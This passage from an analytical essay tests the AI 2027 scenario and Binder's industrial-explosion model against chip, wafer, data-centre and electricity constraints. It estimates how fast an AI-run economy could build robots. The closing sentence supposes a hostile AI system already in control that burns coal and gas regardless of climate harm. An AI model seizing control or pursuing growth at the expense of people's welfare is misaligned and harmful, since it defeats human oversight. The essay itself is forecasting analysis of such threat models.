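The last row is the most recent figure, but it measures share of revenue, not wafers. High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai, and this category includes processors for ordinary computers as well as AI chips. Dean's projections would put AI's share of wafers at only about 10% in 2026, which looks too low now that wafers are scarce and high-performance computing provides two-thirds of revenue. His maximum of 40% seems a reasonable guess for the present, so diverting wafers from other chips could probably double AI chip production about once more.

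Even that doubling would leave other buyers with far fewer chips. Smartphones account for 21% of TSMC's revenue. If revenue is a fair guide to wafers, giving every smartphone wafer to high-performance computing would increase the supply of wafers for high-performance computing by less than a third. The extra AI chips would also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which are already scarce, so the diverted wafers wouldn't become finished AI chips until those supplies grew.

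Once diversion ends, the number of AI chips can grow only as fast as the capacity of the plants that make them. TSMC is more optimistic about this period than Dean, who expects the number of chips to grow by 25% a year after 2027. In January 2026 TSMC forecast that its AI revenue would grow by a percentage in the mid to high fifties each year for five years, and in July Wei said the outlook had become stronger. Higher prices may account for some of that growth, but it's well above Dean's figure.

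### Would chips be the tightest limit on an industrial explosion?

In Binder's model, the economy doubles in about a year once machines do all the work. In the discussion of the model, one reader objected that advanced chip production might not keep up. Chip making is very complex and has long lead times, so even an enormous increase in spending might not double output every year. The reader added that the problem might appear after the fourth doubling rather than the first.

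Binder replied that chips make up too little of the economy's capital to slow it much, and that planners can compensate for long lead times by building more plants at once. In the fastest-growing economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, all electronics account for 6.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. If an economy grows steadily at rate $g$ and a plant takes $L$ years to become useful, planners need this much capacity under construction:

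$$\frac{\text{capacity under construction}}{\text{capacity in use}} = e^{gL} - 1$$

At Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year and a lead time of four years, the middle of Wei's range, the ratio is 9.6, so almost ten chip plants would be under construction for every one in operation. An economy that devoted most of its output to growth could perhaps support this, because the chip sector is small.

But the industry is far from that position today. Capacity that grows 15% a year needs a ratio of only about 0.75. To reach 9.6, builders would have to start a huge number of plants at once and get EUV machines for all of them. At the present pace, those plants would contribute almost nothing for the first two or three years. Binder's reply therefore doesn't cover the first few years after superintelligence.

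Better chip designs would also add computing power in those years without any new plants. If the number of chips grew only 1.25-fold a year but performance per chip kept improving 1.35-fold a year, yearly output of computing power would still double every 16 months. Without better designs, doubling would take 3.1 years. More efficient software could help even more. Dean's leading company cuts its models to a fifth of their size in 2027, and another cut of the same size would be equivalent to 2.3 doublings of chip output. Adding 1.3 doublings from diversion and 0.4 from a year of better designs gives four doublings before new plants are needed. The reader's guess that chips would become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling looks plausible, although the figure for software is very uncertain.

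Another reader suggested that advanced chips might be hard to scale up but that chips made with older processes would be much easier. Processes of about 7nm and older don't need EUV machines, and TSMC reports weak demand for many of its older products, so some of this capacity may be available immediately. The main drawback is that older chips use more electricity. TSMC expects its next major process to use 25–30% less power than 2nm at the same speed. If earlier steps saved as much, a chip three generations old would use 2.4 to 2.9 times as much power for the same work. An AI-run economy that was short of chips might well use older ones anyway, if it could generate the power.

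### How many robots one year's chips could run

The most important reply is that robots may not need much computing power. Binder's central figure, which he takes from Carlsmith, is that 1 petaFLOP per second (a thousand trillion calculations a second) is enough to match a human brain. People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes an average of

$$1 \times \frac{2{,}000}{8{,}760} \approx 0.23 \text{ petaFLOP per second}$$

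A robot that worked day and night would need the full petaFLOP per second. An H100 provides about two petaFLOPs per second at the low numerical precision that Binder assumes. Dean forecast 25 million H100-equivalents for 2026, so that year's chips would provide about 50 million petaFLOPs per second.

The table spans Carlsmith's plausible range. Binder's figure is in the middle, with a hundredth of it in the top row and a hundred times it in the bottom row. The table also allows for chips rarely running at full speed. Dean assumes that AI companies get only about 10% of their chips' maximum performance when they serve users.

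| Computing power to match a brain (petaFLOPs per second) | Robots working nonstop, chips fully used | Robots working nonstop, chips 10% used | AI workers replacing 2,000 hours a year, chips fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 billion | 500 million | 22 billion |
| 1 | 50 million | 5 million | 220 million |
| 100 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 2.2 million |

In the middle row, chip supply would not stop AI 2027's robot build-up. At 10% use, the chips Dean forecasts for 2027 alone could run 12 million robots, a year's production at a million a month, and chip output would keep growing. The robots would compete for those chips with AI research and other uses, but a superintelligent planner could decide which uses to prioritize. In the bottom row, a year's chips could not run even the robots built in one month, so the scenario would fail unless software became much more efficient.

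Dean's own estimates point towards the top of the table. He expects a million H100-equivalents to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. That is 0.04 petaFLOPs per second for each human-speed thinker, a twenty-fifth of Binder's figure. But Dean's copies read and write text and run mostly on specialised chips, while a robot also has to process video and control its body in real time. His figure also assumes the software breakthroughs of AI 2027, so it isn't independent support for the scenario.

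Chips become a more serious problem at the billion robots a year that Todd and Kokotajlo imagine. With Binder's central figure and 10% use, that many robots would require 83 times Dean's figure for 2027 chip output, or 6.4 doublings. At 16 months per doubling, reaching that output would take eight and a half years, about as long as making enough gears. If the chips were fully used, it would take four years. If robots needed as little computing power as Dean's text-based AI systems, the chips made in 2027 could run three billion of them.

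## Electric power and data centres: assumed demand against build rates

Robots and chips both run on electricity, so AI-run industry can grow only as fast as its electricity supply does. One gigawatt (GW) of power is 1,000 megawatts (MW). The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A 1 GW power station running at full output all year would produce 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy.

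### The power AI 2027 assumes

OpenBrain, the leading company in AI 2027, has 2 GW of data centres spread across the United States in late 2025. Dean expects the leading company to reach about 10 GW by December 2027. Both figures look realistic. OpenAI had 1.9 GW in 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026.

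The scenario is bolder about China, which concentrates its computing power in one place, next to the Tianwan nuclear plant. Kokotajlo and colleagues give this site 2 million H100-equivalents and 2 GW in February 2027, then 5 million and 4 GW in August. Real sites are much smaller:

| Site | Date | Power for computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | from June 2026 | 946 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | November 2026 | 1,037 MW |
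| Colossus 2, planned | February 2027 | 1,531 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft), planned | May 2028 | 2,263 MW |

These are Epoch AI's estimates, and about 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They leave out cooling and other overheads, which typically add 20 to 40%. With those included, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 each come to about 1.2 or 1.3 GW, a third of the scenario's Chinese site. In August 2027 the largest planned site would be about half as big as the one in the scenario.

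Builders can expand a site quickly once it has power. Colossus 2 grew from 239 MW in October 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026, a fourfold rise in eight months, according to Epoch AI. New Carlisle grew from 398 to 910 MW in nine months.

The scenario probably also underestimates the power 5 million H100-equivalents would use in China, allowing only 800 watts for each. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW for its hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent. If half of the scenario's computing power came from chips like these and half from chips as efficient as Dean expects for 2026, the site would need about 7 GW. China could supply this fairly easily, especially from an existing power station. Getting the chips would be much harder, since Horinger has less than a sixtieth of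 the scenario's computing power.

Forecasts for the whole industry in 2027 differ more than those for the leading company:

| Forecast for 2027 | What it covers | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | AI worldwide | 62 GW |
| RAND | AI worldwide | 68 GW |
| Dean | AI in the United States | 50 GW |
| Epoch AI | AI in the United States | 20–30 GW |
| Goldman Sachs | all US data centres | 66 GW |

The RAND figure comes from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, and the Epoch AI figure from its own *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Goldman Sachs expects demand from all American data centres to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. Dean's American figure would be three-quarters of that total, which looks high because data centres also run ordinary websites, company databases and video services.

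A lower total would not necessarily delay superintelligence in the scenario, because the race ending depends on OpenBrain getting its 10 GW rather than on the whole industry reaching 62 GW. OpenBrain has about a sixth of the world's AI power at the end of 2027, and it could outbid smaller companies for more.

### Why the largest sites grow faster than total electricity use

Epoch AI estimates that the power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. Electricity use by all data centres rose by only 17% in 2025, and at that rate it would double in 4.4 years. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects it to double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

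Both rates can be right because large AI sites were until recently a very small part of the total. The 93 that the IEA tracks grew from under 2 GW of combined capacity to about 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*, while the world's data centres now have about 120 GW in total. If the other data centres had not grown, the total would have risen from about 105 GW to 120 GW, or roughly 7% a year, even though the AI sites grew almost tenfold.

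The largest single site can also grow without any change in the total, because companies can put new chips on one campus instead of spreading them over ten. Capacity differs from consumption. At full power all year, 120 GW of data centres would use about 1,050 TWh, roughly twice what data centres used in 2025.

But the two growth rates cannot both continue for long. Another tenfold rise would take the tracked AI sites to 170 GW by September 2028, more than all the world's data centres have today. The IEA forecasts much slower growth, with another 120 GW of data centres by the end of the decade, about 90 GW of it for AI. On that forecast, AI capacity would double only about every year and a half, even if the 93 tracked sites were the only AI data centres today.

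RAND forecasts that AI alone will need up to 327 GW in 2030, well above the 240 GW that the IEA expects for all data centres. RAND assumes that the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially. The IEA lowered its forecast to allow for shortages of memory, advanced packaging and power equipment, which it expects to last for years.

Projects already under way also point to slower growth. The planned sites in Epoch AI's data would raise the record for a single site from 1,037 MW in October 2026 to 2,263 MW in May 2028, a doubling time of about 17 months. A developer may still start and finish a larger site before then, as Colossus 2 shows, but would need to find the power within months.

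### Delays in manufacturing and delays in permission

TechRadar, citing the IEA, reports that renewable power projects generally take one to five years and that power lines can take three to five times as long. A solar farm that took two years to build might therefore wait another four to eight years for its power line. Gas plants typically take two or three years to build once the turbines are available, and nuclear plants seldom take less than five years, even in China.

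Whether a superintelligent planner could shorten these times depends on their cause:

| What a builder waits for | Main cause | What could shorten the wait |
|---|---|---|
| A long power line | permits, land rights, local opposition | government orders |
| A grid connection | too little spare capacity, long queues | priority for some users, on-site power |
| Gas turbines and large transformers | limited factory output | new factories, different technology |
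| A nuclear plant | licensing and difficult construction | government orders, better management |

Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply at peak demand. The IEA says that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". Some of the wait in the connection queues there is therefore probably due to projects that will never be built but that grid engineers still have to study. A government that wanted a robot factory running could move it to the front of the queue the same day.

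Priority works less well for turbines, because it only moves them from one buyer to another. The redirected turbines would be enough to power a few special economic zones, but an industrial explosion across the whole economy would first need more turbine factories.

Developers facing a slow grid usually generate power on site. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 publicly announced data-centre projects of over 100 MW since early 2021. The largest are AI campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to build their own power supply, separate from the grid. Other developers plan to combine a grid connection with smaller generators.

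Most of this power would come from gas. As of August 2026, the IEA had found plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to American data centres, nearly the capacity of all the gas plants in the European Union, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. The IEA found plans for 11 GW in Canada and only 4 GW in the rest of the world. The American plans total almost three times the power that Goldman Sachs expects all US data centres to need in 2027.

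On-site gas generation avoids the long power line and the connection queue, but it makes the turbine shortage worse. Solar panels and batteries need no turbines and, on a large enough site, no grid connection. However, they need much more land and equipment for the same steady supply, which also slows growth.

### Power for 12 million robots

Binder assumes that a working robot draws about one kilowatt, so the 12 million robots that AI 2027's zones make in a year would need

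$$12{,}000{,}000 \times 1 \text{ kW} = 12 \text{ GW}$$

This covers only the robots' bodies. By Binder's central estimate, each robot also needs half an H100, or five H100s if the chips run at 10% of their maximum. Dean expects chips made in 2027 to need 550 watts per H100-equivalent, including cooling.

| | Per robot | 12 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 1 kW | 12 GW |
| Computing, chips fully used | 0.28 kW | 3.3 GW |
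| Computing, chips 10% used | 2.75 kW | 33 GW |

The total is between 15 and 45 GW, so the data centres could easily use more electricity than the robots. Some of that power would already be available, because AI companies could switch chips from research to running robots. Even the higher computing figure is about half of the 62 GW that Dean expects AI data centres to have by the end of 2027.

The United States added about 49 GW of generating capacity in 2024, including batteries, according to the US Energy Information Administration. China added about 430 GW that year, including 277 GW of solar, according to its National Energy Administration. Nominally, 12 GW is about a quarter of a year's additions in the United States and under 3% of China's.

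But these statistics measure maximum output, and solar panels produce nothing at night. If panels averaged a fifth of their maximum output, 12 GW of steady power would take 60 GW of panels. That is more than the United States added from all sources in 2024, but less than a quarter of the solar capacity China added that year. The high estimate of 45 GW would take 225 GW of panels, about four-fifths of the solar capacity China added.

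An AI-run economy could also take power from existing users. By Epoch AI's figures, 30 GW is about 5% of average American generation and 2.5% of China's, so the robots' 12 GW would be about 2% of American generation or 1% of China's. Other customers would pay more for electricity, and some factories might close, but neither country would need new power stations to run the first year's robots. As with car plants and chip wafers, diversion would only delay the need for new capacity.

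Making the robots would add fairly little to this demand. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours, so smelting the metal for an 80-kilogram robot made entirely of aluminium would take 1.2 megawatt-hours. The robot would use that much electricity in 50 days of nonstop work. The mines, steelworks and new factories of a growing economy would need far more, which is one reason utilities take about four years to double in Binder's model of the transition.

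Power becomes a much tighter limit if robot production keeps doubling. After three doublings, each year's robots would need 96 GW for their bodies alone. Supplying that from solar would take 480 GW of panels, more than all the generating capacity China added in 2024. At the billion robots a year that Todd and Kokotajlo imagine, each year's production would need 1,000 GW, about 1.7 times the combined average output of all US power stations. Demand would be lower if robots used less power or worked at different times, but probably not ten times lower.

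Electricity shortages are therefore unlikely to stop AI 2027's build-up in 2028, particularly in China. They could easily slow it in the following years, when the scenario's robots fill the zones and spread across the oceans, unless solar factories expand about as fast as robot factories.

### Growth on solar or nuclear power

Binder's modelled economy would outgrow the world's oil after about one doubling, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* also calculates how fast that economy could grow if a single energy source supplied its whole grid and electricity replaced fossil fuels everywhere else. These growth rates assume wartime operation and account for the cost of robots and computing, but not for construction delays.

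| Energy source | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar without batteries (2030 costs) | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind (2030 costs) | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear (2030 costs) | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries (2030 costs) | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

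Part of the difference comes from higher demand for electricity. In Binder's model, machines need 42% more electricity when they stop burning fuel, even though an electric motor gets about three times as much work from a unit of energy as an engine.

The larger part comes from the timing of the costs. The owner of a gas plant buys a fairly cheap machine, then pays for fuel every year. The owner of a solar farm or nuclear plant pays for most of the energy up front, by building the equipment. This is a serious disadvantage in a fast-growing economy, because the steel and labour used for a solar farm today could instead have built factories that doubled in number within a year or so.

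Suppose that $100 of solar panels saves $10 of gas a year for 20 years. If the economy grows at the continuous rate $g$ and reinvests its output, those savings are worth

$$\frac{10}{g}\left(1 - e^{-20g}\right)$$

dollars today. At an ordinary return of 5% a year, they are worth $126, so the panels are a good investment. At 0.45 a year they are worth only $22, and a planner who wanted the fastest growth would burn gas for as long as it lasted. (The example is only an illustration and does not use Binder's costs.)

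Batteries account for most of the slowdown from switching to solar. Moving from fossil fuels to solar without storage lowers the annual growth rate by 0.11, and adding four hours of batteries lowers it by another 0.23. With the battery costs expected for 2035, the growth rate would rise from 0.45 to 0.49.

Four hours of storage would not power an economy through a winter night, so a real solar economy might grow more slowly than the model predicts. It could use fewer batteries by running its most power-hungry plants only in daylight, but those plants would then sit idle more than half the time, and the growth rates in the table depend on running them around the clock. The model also leaves out power lines and backup plants. In practice, builders would mix sources, since wind often blows at night and a few gas plants could cover the worst weeks.

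The nuclear figure is probably too high for the first years of a build-up because it excludes construction time, and reactors take longer to build than almost anything else in the economy. Solar farms are much quicker to build, so a planner in a hurry might choose them despite their lower growth rate in the table.

The switch to clean power that Binder expects is also partly a choice. People have used only 16% of the world's recoverable natural gas, and he estimates that geological limits on gas would not matter much until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last even longer, but he expects the economy to move away from it because burning so much would be catastrophic for the climate. A hostile AI system already in control might not care about that, so its industry could keep growing on coal and gas for about three doublings before it had to bear the full cost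 of batteries or reactors.
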